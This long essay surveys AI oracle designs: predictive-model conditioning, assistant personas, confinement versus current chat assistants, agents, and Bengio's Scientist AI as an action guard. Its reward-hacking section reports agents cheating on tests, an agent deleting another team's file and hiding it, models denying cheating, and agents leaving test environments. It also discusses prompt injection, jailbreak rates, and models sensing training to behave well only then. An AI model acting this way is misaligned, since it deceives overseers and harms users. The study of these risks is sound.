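Hubinger had won a prize in the 2019 contest for a way of letting people consult an oracle. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) looked for a safe way to get advanced work from a language model that was in fact a predictor. They picture such a model as having some understanding of the world and of its "cameras", the process by which events become web pages and web pages become training data. Given a prompt, the model predicts how the text would continue in the sort of world that would contain it. This can involve reasoning backwards in time, since treasure dug up in Toronto tomorrow was probably already there yesterday.

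They propose describing a situation in which capable people have written what you need, then asking the model what the text says. For example, the prompt might be the top of a page from the AI Alignment Forum in 2050. This is close to Wei Dai's forum question, but nobody has to do the research after an erasure, because the model extrapolates from text that already exists. The method therefore takes much less work, but it also means that nobody ever compares the model's answer with what the researchers would have written.

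Hubinger and colleagues tried a simple version on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it continued, "Unfortunately, there is no single solution to the AI alignment problem." They point out that a paper with that title probably wouldn't contain a solution. When they changed the title to that of a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote in an introduction that the report "presents a full solution". The new prompt had only made such a claim more likely, because users can specify what a document looks like but not that it is correct.

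Future dates in prompts also cause problems. A related model often judged newspaper articles inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, even when it had judged the same articles authentic with earlier dates. A prompt dated 2050 may therefore produce what someone today would write while pretending to live in 2050. Developers might reduce this problem by labelling every training document with its true date and source, so that the model learns to rely on the labels.

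### When the likeliest author is an AI

The researchers worry most about who the model will assume wrote the text it is predicting. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by two exceptional humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by computers. If AI becomes good at research, asking the model for exceptionally good research will likewise mean asking it to predict an AI's output.

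Some invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose AI systems write 10% of the texts of a certain kind, such as reports on AI safety, and people write the rest. Suppose also that a fraction q of the human texts reach the quality a user asks for, and that an AI text is 50 times likelier to reach it. Then

P(AI author | required quality) = (0.10 × 50q) / (0.10 × 50q + 0.90 × q) = 5 / 5.9 ≈ 85%

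The first request never mentions AI, but it describes a text that an AI probably wrote. If a user instead asks for more ordinary work, which an AI is only twice as likely as a human to achieve, the chance that an AI wrote the text falls to about 18%.

An AI author is dangerous if it has reasons to mislead its readers. A hostile AI could publish research designed to manipulate anyone who read a prediction of it, much like the message in cousin_it's bucket chain. The predictive model could cause harm without being superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who is trying hard to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write, and they say it would be very unwise to follow that researcher's advice.

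An OpenAI model already showed what may be a small sign of the problem when it completed an article called "The future of AI" with the line "This article was written by an AI writer." But the model had received further training, which may have biased it towards describing itself as an AI.

Predicting the future is fairly safe if hostile AI is unlikely to arise. But if it is likely to arise, the predictions will often come from it, so the method fails when people most need help.

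Most of the remedies are meant to make a human author more likely. Users could ask about the next few months, or describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. However, a hidden superintelligence might already exist, and might fake whatever evidence the prompt describes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to such an AI existing, and one in a million to people producing the requested research. If the AI would certainly fake the research, an AI author is a hundred times more likely than a human one. Adding detail to the prompt doesn't help if the AI could have faked that detail too.

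Developers could lower this starting probability by training only on text from before powerful AI existed, but they would lose a lot of useful data. They could instead keep recent human text and remove everything that AI wrote. But if they missed some, the model would learn that its documents can have AI authors, and even if they removed it all, a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wanted. A cleaned training set might also help with self-fulfilling predictions. Hiding one model's forecast isn't enough if other AIs are predicting that forecast and publishing their own, so the researchers would prefer to have the model predict a world without any powerful AI.

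Alternatively, the prompt could describe a world in which developers have adopted a safer way of building AI, so that any AI that wrote the predicted text would probably be benign. But users would need to know what that safer way is, and if they did, they might do better to build AI that way themselves.

Splitting a large problem into small pieces would make each answer less remarkable and so more plausible as a human's work. The pieces have to be independent, because a prompt that contains a year's worth of research produced overnight already looks like the work of an AI. Each piece also adds a risk that the answer will imitate a hostile AI. If 1% of answers did so, independently of one another, a set of a hundred would include at least one such answer about 63% of the time.

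The remaining option is to limit what users ask for. They could request steadily more impressive work and stop once the answers no longer improve, since further requests would add risk without benefit. This restricts the method to work that some conceivable group of people could do. Hubinger and colleagues accepted this limit and hoped that work at the upper end of human ability would be enough to help researchers find another method for more capable systems.

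### Whether assistants are still predictors

Careful prompts of this kind work only if the model is still a predictor when people use it. Companies train their models further on sample conversations and on ratings of the models' replies, a stage called post-training. Hubinger and colleagues considered it plausible but uncertain that this acts like a permanent prompt, narrowing the predictor to one kind of author. They suggested that it might instead turn the predictor into an agent that pursues high ratings, in which case describing a safer situation in the prompt would offer little protection.

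Marks and colleagues at Anthropic argue that a model learns to portray many characters during its original training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. Their best evidence is that a model trained to insert security holes into code that users had requested also began to express a wish to harm people. This did not happen when the training requests openly asked for insecure code. The model seems to have learned what sort of character would write each reply. Someone who secretly sabotages a program is probably malicious, while someone who writes a faulty program on request is just being helpful.

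In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a model's internal activity that separates the Assistant from less similar characters. In a conversation with a simulated user in distress, one model gradually moved along this direction away from the Assistant. Marks and colleagues report that the same direction exists before post-training, when it appears to represent helpful human professionals. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that models encode emotion equally well before and after post-training. These results make it likely that post-training reuses much of what the predictor had already learned, but they don't rule out that something else in the system has goals.

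A coin-flip test challenges the idea that a post-trained model is still a neutral predictor simulating a character. The prompt is an unfinished message from a user, who will request a harmless task if a coin lands one way and a harmful task if it lands the other. The message stops just before the result. A pure predictor should give heads and tails about equal chances, and the Assistant's preferences shouldn't affect the prediction, because the user is writing the message. In one example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an 88% chance to the side that led to a question about dice, and 1% to the side that led to a request for help with a mass poisoning. Before post-training, the same model typically treated the coin as fair.

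In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) repeated the test on three families of downloadable models, using 400 prompts that balanced the order of the tasks and the sides of the coin. The models showed little or no preference before post-training. Afterwards, most favoured the harmless task, and larger models usually did so more strongly. The harmless side averaged 83% in Qwen 2.5 14B, a mid-sized model, and 54% in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The figure fell to 43% in a version of the Llama model that other researchers had trained to give bad advice about extreme sports. That training included only ordinary requests from users, so it contained no evidence that users want anything harmful.

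Nguyen also traced the preference through the training of OLMo 3.1, whose developers publish a copy of the model from each stage. The preference appeared when the model was trained on pairs of better and worse chat replies, but a sister model trained on pairs of better and worse reasoning never acquired it. Nguyen thinks the Assistant's character may be carrying over into the model's representation of the user, or the predictor itself may have acquired preferences, but the experiments don't show which.

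Training on stories can also change the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking other people for advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none in which the user stayed polite. In other experiments, it picked up habits more readily from helpful characters than from dismissive ones. This fits the idea that the Assistant is made partly from the human characters it resembles. But the stories contained no AI and no information about how an AI assistant behaves, and *Story Imprinting* suggests that the result may conflict with the account that Marks and colleagues propose. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the related worry that an assistant pieced together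 from many speakers may inherit values nobody intended.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. At one extreme, the underlying network has alien goals and plays the Assistant only while that is useful. At the other, the network has no more goals than the laws of physics do, and any goals belong to the characters. In between, they describe a simple mechanism that chooses among characters. Suppose a model can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to portray Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob honestly doesn't know the results, so a test of each character's honesty would not catch the false impression the user gets.

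In the coin test, researchers could measure how far each model's preferences had shifted its prediction because a fair coin is known to have a 50% chance of landing heads. If the same preferences affect forecasts of real events, such as whether a new drug will harm patients, there will be no agreed figure to compare the forecasts with.

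## Chat assistants compared with the oracle that was imagined

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it resembled an oracle. It answered typed questions with text, and it could not access the web or operate anything. But OpenAI had not designed it to follow the 2012 advice on confinement, and the companies that run chat assistants today follow some of that advice by accident and ignore most of the rest.

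### The 2012 advice and current practice

Chat assistants most closely match the imagined oracle in how their memory works. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wanted keepers to reset their oracle after each run and keep its knowledge in a store it could not alter. A language model's knowledge is in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and these do not change during a conversation. The model computes each reply from the weights and the text so far, and it starts each new conversation from the same state.

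Companies have since weakened this reset, because an assistant that forgets everything is less useful. Many assistants now save notes about a user and add them to later prompts. An engineer designing a bulldozer cab no longer has to explain the project every morning, but the assistant also receives some of its own earlier output. The 2012 oracle could see its earlier answers only if an engineer included them in a new question. Some companies also train new models partly on users' conversations, so one model's answers can affect what its successor learns.

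In the 2012 proposal, the oracle's keepers were supposed to know what they had told it. Nobody has read all of the trillions of words used to train a large model, and an assistant with a search engine can also read pages published that morning. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page to control the assistant that reads it. This attack, known as indirect prompt injection, would not reach an oracle sealed off from the web. The security startup Gray Swan includes it in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's own safety tests.

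Confinement has almost disappeared. Companies run many copies of an assistant at once in large data centres, whereas the imagined oracle was one machine in a known place. A company could shut down its own service, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and nobody can recall every copy.

Users also don't follow the 2012 advice to ask narrow questions and avoid long, undirected conversations. More than a billion people now use AI, and they ask about medical symptoms, their marriages and how to run a company, in conversations that can last for hours. Few think they are guarding anything, so they have less reason than a trained keeper to watch for whether the machine is persuading them.

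Companies also don't keep the answers short. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced 27,000 tokens per task at its highest effort setting, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 produced 78,000. At roughly four letters per token and one bit per letter, 27,000 tokens can carry about 100,000 bits, compared with 1.6 bits for a choice among "yes", "no" and "undetermined".

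Companies restrict the subject of an answer instead, for example by training assistants to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. Gray Swan tests how well these safeguards resist attacks. Attempts succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of OpenAI's model. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. These safeguards address misuse by the person asking, which Wilson and Bostrom had worried about, but they do much less to stop an assistant from misleading an innocent user.

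Benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers, partly resemble Armstrong's random checks. Testers often keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them. Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 60% of its main index on private questions or withheld answers. But benchmark questions are written for the test rather than sampled from those users ask, and users usually act on an assistant's answers without anyone checking them first.

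### When a model does not know

One of these benchmarks, AA-Omniscience, measures whether a model admits that it does not know a fact. Its first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis (2025) explained that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage models, and the laboratories that train them, to attempt every question.

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points and "undetermined" scores zero. A model whose best guess has probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average by guessing. This is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If c is zero, every guess is worth making. If c is 1, the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong, and if c is 9, only when it is more than 90% sure.

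An oracle that may answer "undetermined" needs some threshold like this. If the threshold is too low, the bulldozer firm gets confident answers that are really guesses. If it is too high, the firm hears "undetermined" whenever it asks about next year's steel prices, because not even a superintelligence could be certain of them. The right threshold also depends on the question, since a wrong answer about a brake, unlike one about paint, could kill someone.

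Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The firm calls this share the hallucination rate. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from the same autumn, gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The comparison is not exact, because the firm ran Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and the OpenAI and Anthropic models at maximum effort.

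These differences matter a great deal to readers. Suppose two models each answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly. The first, with a rate of 59%, answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and declines 16, so 28% of the answers it gives are wrong. The second, with a rate of 4%, answers one or two wrongly and declines 38, so fewer than 3% of its answers are wrong. Both models know the same amount, but readers can safely rely on only the second without checking its answers.

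However, a model can also get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* showed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that knows very little compared with the leaders. The highest accuracy was 67%, for Claude Fable 5.1.

Developers can reduce guessing without making a model decline questions it could have answered. The guessing rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis found no loss of accuracy. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, but Artificial Analysis had revised the questions by then, so it is unclear whether the newer model guesses more.

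The 2012 study focused mostly on an oracle that lies to achieve a goal. A chat assistant can give a false answer without any such motive, by guessing wrong. The reader has the same difficulty detecting the error, since a guess can look exactly like a reliable answer.

### Answers that nobody has to trust

People can avoid this difficulty when an answer is easy to check. The clearest case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that the company's AI, Claude, had helped to find (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified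 it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed it with separate computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

A person who read one line every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need more than five years to finish the proof. Nobody has to read it to know the theorem is true, because a small program called the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. People don't have to trust Claude to be honest, but they do have to trust the kernel, and they have to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem to be sure that the machine proved the Riemann hypothesis and not something that merely resembles it.

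The proof fits Richard Ngo's guess that this problem would not call for a plan to gain power, though one success can't settle what most possible plans would involve. A correct proof could still contain a hidden message, a worry raised in Armstrong's contest, and seventeen million lines leave plenty of room for one. Rubinstein's checks also confirmed a version that appeared on 25 November, which has 76,000 lines, still enough to hide a message. Such a message poses little risk to a keeper who only runs the checker, but more to a mathematician who reads the proof to learn from it.

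Few answers can be checked this reliably. Programmers can test software automatically, but a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. A new malaria drug needs years of trials, and a company that reorganises on an oracle's advice can't find out how it would have done otherwise. For some questions, such as whether a railway should go through a village, people don't agree on what would make an answer right.

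Current models are also weaker on questions whose answers can't be checked automatically. The nonprofit METR, which measures what AI systems can do, asked models to design new tests of AI ability and to score philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did.

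Reinforcement learning, a training method that adjusts a model towards whatever earned a high score, is part of the explanation. It works best when a computer can calculate the score. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research organisation Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but warned that there may not have been the same acceleration in work that is harder to check.

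This is partly good news for anyone who wants to use an oracle they don't trust, since its abilities may grow fastest where users need to trust it least. But people would also want its advice on medicine, politics and the control of AI, where a bad answer is harder to spot.

### Why the answerers became agents

A programmer can turn a chat assistant into an agent with a short loop that prompts the model for a command, runs it, adds the result to the prompt and repeats. Tallinn described almost the same loop to Karnofsky in 2011. Within months of ChatGPT's release, developers were connecting language models to web browsers and other programs. OpenAI's description of *GPT-6 Astra* lists computer use and web browsing as the model's first two strengths, ahead of software engineering and science.

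Commenters on *Dreams of Friendliness* argued in 2008 that anyone who limited a machine to answering questions would be at a competitive disadvantage. The writer Gwern Branwen developed this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay argues that agents will be worth more than tools, because a tool has to wait for a person to approve and carry out every action. It adds that agents will also be more intelligent, because they can learn how to learn, for instance by choosing which experiment to run or which data to look at next.

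The longer the jobs that a machine can manage, the more its owner loses by making it stop after every answer. Suppose that fixing a fault in the bulldozer's control software takes 500 steps, such as running a test, reading the result and changing a line of code. If an engineer spends two minutes carrying out each step that an oracle recommends, the job takes almost 17 hours of the engineer's time. An agent does all 500 steps itself, and the engineer only has to check the result.

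Those jobs have become much longer. METR measures their length by a "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

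These figures strongly support the argument about value, with two reservations. A model that fails half the time on 27-hour tasks needs somebody to check its work. The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks whose answers METR can check. Where success depends on judgement, an owner still has good reason to have the machine stop and ask, as Drexler expected.

The evidence for Branwen's claim about intelligence is more mixed. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a measure that gives models no outside tools, though it had too little earlier data to be confident. It suggested that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on work without tools. Reinforcement learning seems to have made models better at programming and mathematics, but most of what they know still comes from predicting a fixed body of text. A model can also learn by reinforcement and still only answer questions, as the first version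 of ChatGPT did after OpenAI trained it partly on people's ratings of its replies.

Another argument for agents applies even without competitors. *Tools want to become agents* describes an owner who asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources the owner already has. These include the tool itself, which may be better than anyone on the staff at carrying out the plan. If the bulldozer firm asks how to cut the price of steel, the best honest answer may be to let the program negotiate with the suppliers. The firm would then make the program an agent by following good advice, even if the program didn't want anything.

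Customers have mostly been willing to use agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, says that laboratories are trying to build agents because doing so makes business sense and users want them. Yudkowsky and Soares want companies to stop building ever more capable AI, but the companies' own advertising supports this account.

### Cheating for a score

In 2019 Wei Dai compared two systems, one trying to do its task and the other trying to get a good score. They behave alike only while neither can tamper with the scoring. Agents can often tamper with it, so researchers can now see how often they do.

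Gray Swan measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that fools the scoring or defeats the purpose of the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios. In one, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams of programmers. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

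In December 2026 the tracker showed these shares of runs in which an agent cheated:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX's AI division | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

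Cheating can't be an unavoidable result of training a capable model, because the rates differ widely and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is among the most capable models in the table, cheats least. But the low rates are not negligible. If GPT-6.2 Astra did a thousand jobs a day for a company, and each was as likely to prompt cheating as these scenarios, it would cheat on about eight of them. Most ordinary jobs are presumably less likely to prompt cheating.

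Even a model that rarely cheats alone may cheat when it works with other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% went on to cheat. On new problems, with no earlier work to look at, 70% of agents cheated again if they had once seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not.

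Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This supports the 2012 advice to keep several oracles from communicating. It is also a problem for Drexler's plan to have many services criticise one another, because critics that read each other's reports may all pick up the same bad behaviour.

An oracle that hides its own cheating would be worse still, because its operators depend on what it tells them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AI companies have also disclosed cases in which agents left their test environments.

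An agent that deletes another team's file to finish its job is choosing actions in the world by whether they complete its task. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument depended on that premise but had not established it for oracles. The agent is not gathering resources for a long-range plan, though, and none of the behavior described here amounts to the computronium scenario. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, also mentions an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways.

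### Safe answers and short-lived limits

The chat assistants of 2022 and early 2023 answered questions on almost any subject, and there is no known case in which one used its answers to acquire computers or get itself released. People who think the old fears were exaggerated can cite this as good evidence that a machine can be useful without the motives that Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because those assistants could not have carried out an elaborate escape plan even if they had wanted to. They had also learned mostly by predicting text, while developers have since rewarded their successors much more heavily for getting results.

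ChatGPT was limited to answers for only a few months, which suggests that such a limit does not last. It does not show that a deliberate limit would fail, because OpenAI had not adopted this one as a lasting safeguard. Laws that require human approval of new drugs have survived a good deal of commercial pressure. A similar law for AI would have to cover everyone who can run a capable model, including anyone who has downloaded the weights and can write a short program to run the model in a loop.

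The evidence that the limit disappears unless somebody enforces it is the stronger of the two, because it concerns what companies have already done, not what a far more capable machine might do. It also makes the early assistants less reassuring. A company that wants its answerer to finish long jobs has a reason to train the model on whether the jobs succeed, and that training can produce an agent that cheats even if the original answerer had no motive to.

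## Scientist AI, a new proposal for a non-agentic answerer

Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build an answerer without training it on results. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it Scientist AI and compares it to the oracles of 2012 and 2017. Those designs started from a powerful machine that might already have dangerous goals, while Bengio's group wants to train one that never acquires them.

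The system has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, each written as statements about what causes what. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true.

### Two theories about a cracked blade

The weight of a theory depends on how simple it is and how well it explains the data. Every extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight. The system then multiplies that weight by the probability of the data if the theory were true.

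Suppose the bulldozer firm starts using a new steel, and a blade cracks on a mild day. One theory is that the steel turns brittle in the cold and that this crack was bad luck. Another is that the supplier hardened one batch badly. The cold theory takes two bits fewer to write, so it starts with four times the weight, 80% against 20%. But it gave a crack on a mild day only a 10% chance, while the batch theory gave it 60%. Multiplying gives

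cold: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
batch: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

and dividing each by their total, 0.20, gives weights of 40% and 60%.

The firm now asks whether a blade from a sound batch will crack at a site where the temperature is −30 °C. The cold theory puts the chance at 90% and the batch theory at 2%. The inference machine's answer is the weighted average:

P(crack) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.02 ≈ 37%

A system that used only the more likely theory would have answered 2%. Bengio and colleagues argue that ordinary training allows this kind of overconfidence because it doesn't penalize a network for relying entirely on one of several equally good explanations.

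The firm can also use the disagreement to choose what to test. If engineers chill a sound blade to −30 °C, load it and find that it survives, the weight of the cold theory drops to about 6% and the predicted risk to 8%. If a second blade survives, the risk falls below 3%. They would learn much less from a test on a mild day, since both theories predict that a sound blade would survive it. Bengio and colleagues would train another network to propose experiments according to how much each is expected to reduce the uncertainty, and people could then carry them out. They think a machine could speed up science this way without pursuing goals of its own.

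No computer can average over every possible theory, so Bengio and colleagues propose training one neural network to produce theories roughly in proportion to their weights and another to approximate the average. The first network can invent any number of examples to train the second. The researchers compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing well takes a large network. AlphaGo became superhuman by training on games generated from those rules. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the answers closer to the single correct probability, making the system safer and more accurate.

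The search can still miss a theory. The paper compares it to exploring a mountain range with only an altimeter, when nobody can rule out a higher peak elsewhere. If the world model never proposed the cold theory, the firm would be told 2% and would have no sign that anything was missing. Including every theory that human scientists have suggested would help, but not with a hazard that nobody has thought of. Researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in narrow fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models.

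### What people write and what is true

A language model may repeat a forum post's mistake about how often to grease a bearing. Scientist AI's training data would instead record that a certain member wrote, on a certain date, that the bearing needs grease once a week. The claim that the bearing needs weekly grease would be a separate statement, and the system would have to judge whether it is true from all its evidence.

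Bengio and colleagues, who set out a formal version of the proposal in July 2026, call this step contextualisation. Only direct measurements, outputs of computations and proven results enter the data as facts. Everything else is recorded as something somebody said. In their example, it is true that the Flat Earth Society claimed the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, but the claim fits so badly with other data that it should be given a probability close to zero. A user could then ask what the forum would say or how often the bearing needs grease, and get different answers.

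Outside science and mathematics, though, nearly all the data would be records of what people said, so the system would have to learn to judge claims in subjects where it had seen hardly any confirmed facts. Bengio and colleagues expect it to manage because one fact can explain many reports. If the bearing wears out without daily grease, that explains the manufacturer's tests, the repair bills and the complaints. But a widespread mistake can also explain why many people say the same thing, and where nobody has measured anything, the system may have little evidence to tell a fact from a mistake. The researchers present their expectation as an assumption to test, and they specify what contextualisation must achieve without giving a finished method.

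### Why it would have no goals

In the 2025 proposal, agency has three "pillars": intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goal-directedness. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but have almost no ability to act. Bengio and colleagues think dangerous agency needs all three pillars, so they propose keeping the intelligence and restricting the other two.

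The Scientist AI proposal defines a goal as a preference for one outcome over another when nothing else distinguishes them. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts pictures by how well each label fits the data has none, but it would acquire one if its designers counted one label twice as heavily as another. For Scientist AI, the data and the starting weights fix a single correct probability for each question. A perfectly trained system would therefore have no choice to make, and would report that probability regardless of what people then did with the answer. Yudkowsky's point that an answerer needs a target still holds, but the target here is a probability rather than a state of the world.

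The system also keeps no memory between questions, and developers may not adjust it based on the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues call such training "consequence-invariant". Developers often save several versions of a network during training and keep the best. Here they must judge each version by how well it explains the fixed data, to avoid the danger Hudson described of favouring versions that make their own forecasts come true.

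Developers may include the consequences of an answer in the data for a later system, but only as one more observation to explain. This rule would be easier to follow in a laboratory than in a market. If several companies sold such predictors and customers kept the ones whose advice seemed to work best, the customers would be selecting predictors by their results, which the developers had avoided doing.

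### A guard for other machines

Bengio's group expects companies to build agents anyway, and proposes using Scientist AI to check the agents' actions. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that the action would break it, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold.

Suppose an agent that schedules the firm's machines proposes sending the new blade to the −30 °C site, where a crack could injure someone. Every crack counts as harm, and the threshold is 5%. A guard that relied on the likelier theory would estimate a 2% risk and approve the plan. The averaging guard estimates 37% and blocks it. After two blades have survived the cold-room test, the averaging guard's estimate falls below 3% and it approves the plan.

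Averaging can also hide a danger that only an unlikely theory predicts. If the cold theory had a weight of only 1%, the predicted risk would be 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 2.9%, and the plan would go ahead even though the blade would have a 90% chance of cracking under that theory. Bengio and colleagues also suggest a stricter rule, which blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible interpretation makes it dangerous. If 1% counted as plausible enough, this rule would block the plan, along with a great many harmless ones.

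The threshold also has to be lower for longer tasks. If an agent takes 500 steps and each carries an independent 1% risk of harm, the chance of at least one harm is over 99%. To keep the total risk near 1%, a guard would have to limit each step's risk to about one in 50,000, and it would need extremely accurate estimates to distinguish that from one in 5,000.

The 2026 version compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer. This makes sense when withholding an answer could also cause harm, as it might when a doctor asks about an emergency. But a rise from 2% to 4% and a rise from one in a million to two in a million both roughly double the odds, so a guard that used only this comparison would treat them alike.

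### What LawZero has done so far

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reports initial funding of $40 million from philanthropists. The Logic reports US$30 million, which is about the same amount if the first figure is in Canadian dollars. It also mentions a later grant from the Gates Foundation.

The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) names LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the two countries had committed up to C$300 million. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will help pay for a Berlin office and a partnership to provide computing power in Canada.

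The published work is mostly theory. Besides the 2025 proposal and the 2026 safety argument, LawZero has released a non-technical overview, which describes a "generator" that comes up with ideas and a neutral "estimator" that judges them. The experiments LawZero lists among its research use existing language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence of a text, by switching off some of the activity or adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence it had been reading when they did this.

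Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, found the sentence easily, often without a mistake. They could also learn from labelled examples to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart. Qwen3-32B could do this to some extent without examples, and did better as the disturbance grew stronger.

Developers have used the switching-off method, called dropout, during training, and they sometimes add noise when a model is in use. A model that can tell the two apart might work out whether it is being trained, regardless of the text it is given. A system with hidden goals could then behave well only while training could still change it. The result is a reason to want a predictor without goals, but it is not evidence that LawZero can build one.

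In July 2026, LawZero (2026) said computing resources donated by NVIDIA would help it train and test the core components at scale. According to the safety argument published that month, the full predictor should not start from an existing language model, because such models have learned to imitate people. Adapting one could still provide early evidence about the method. Under the 2025 plan, adapted language models would also serve as guards in the short term.

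### Goals that nobody put in

Since 2019, critics of oracles have objected that training may produce a system with goals its designers never chose. The 2025 reply is that a theory with a hidden goal is at a disadvantage. Ten extra bits of instructions make a theory 1,024 times less likely before any data is considered, and any computing used on a secret plan leaves less for accurate predictions. This argument is reasonable for theories in the world model but weaker for the inference machine, because that network's weights might contain a goal that doesn't appear in any theory.

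Bengio and colleagues address this in 2026 with a theorem. Take all the predictors that fit the training data equally well. Let R be the largest share of them that would be dangerous if chosen at random, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share. Then

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes the dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the risk is at most one in a million.

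They expect R to be tiny because a serious plot would need the guard to underestimate the danger repeatedly. If a plot depended on thirty such errors, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, all thirty would occur once in 10³⁰ cases. They expect C to be modest because the training does not reward answers for their consequences.

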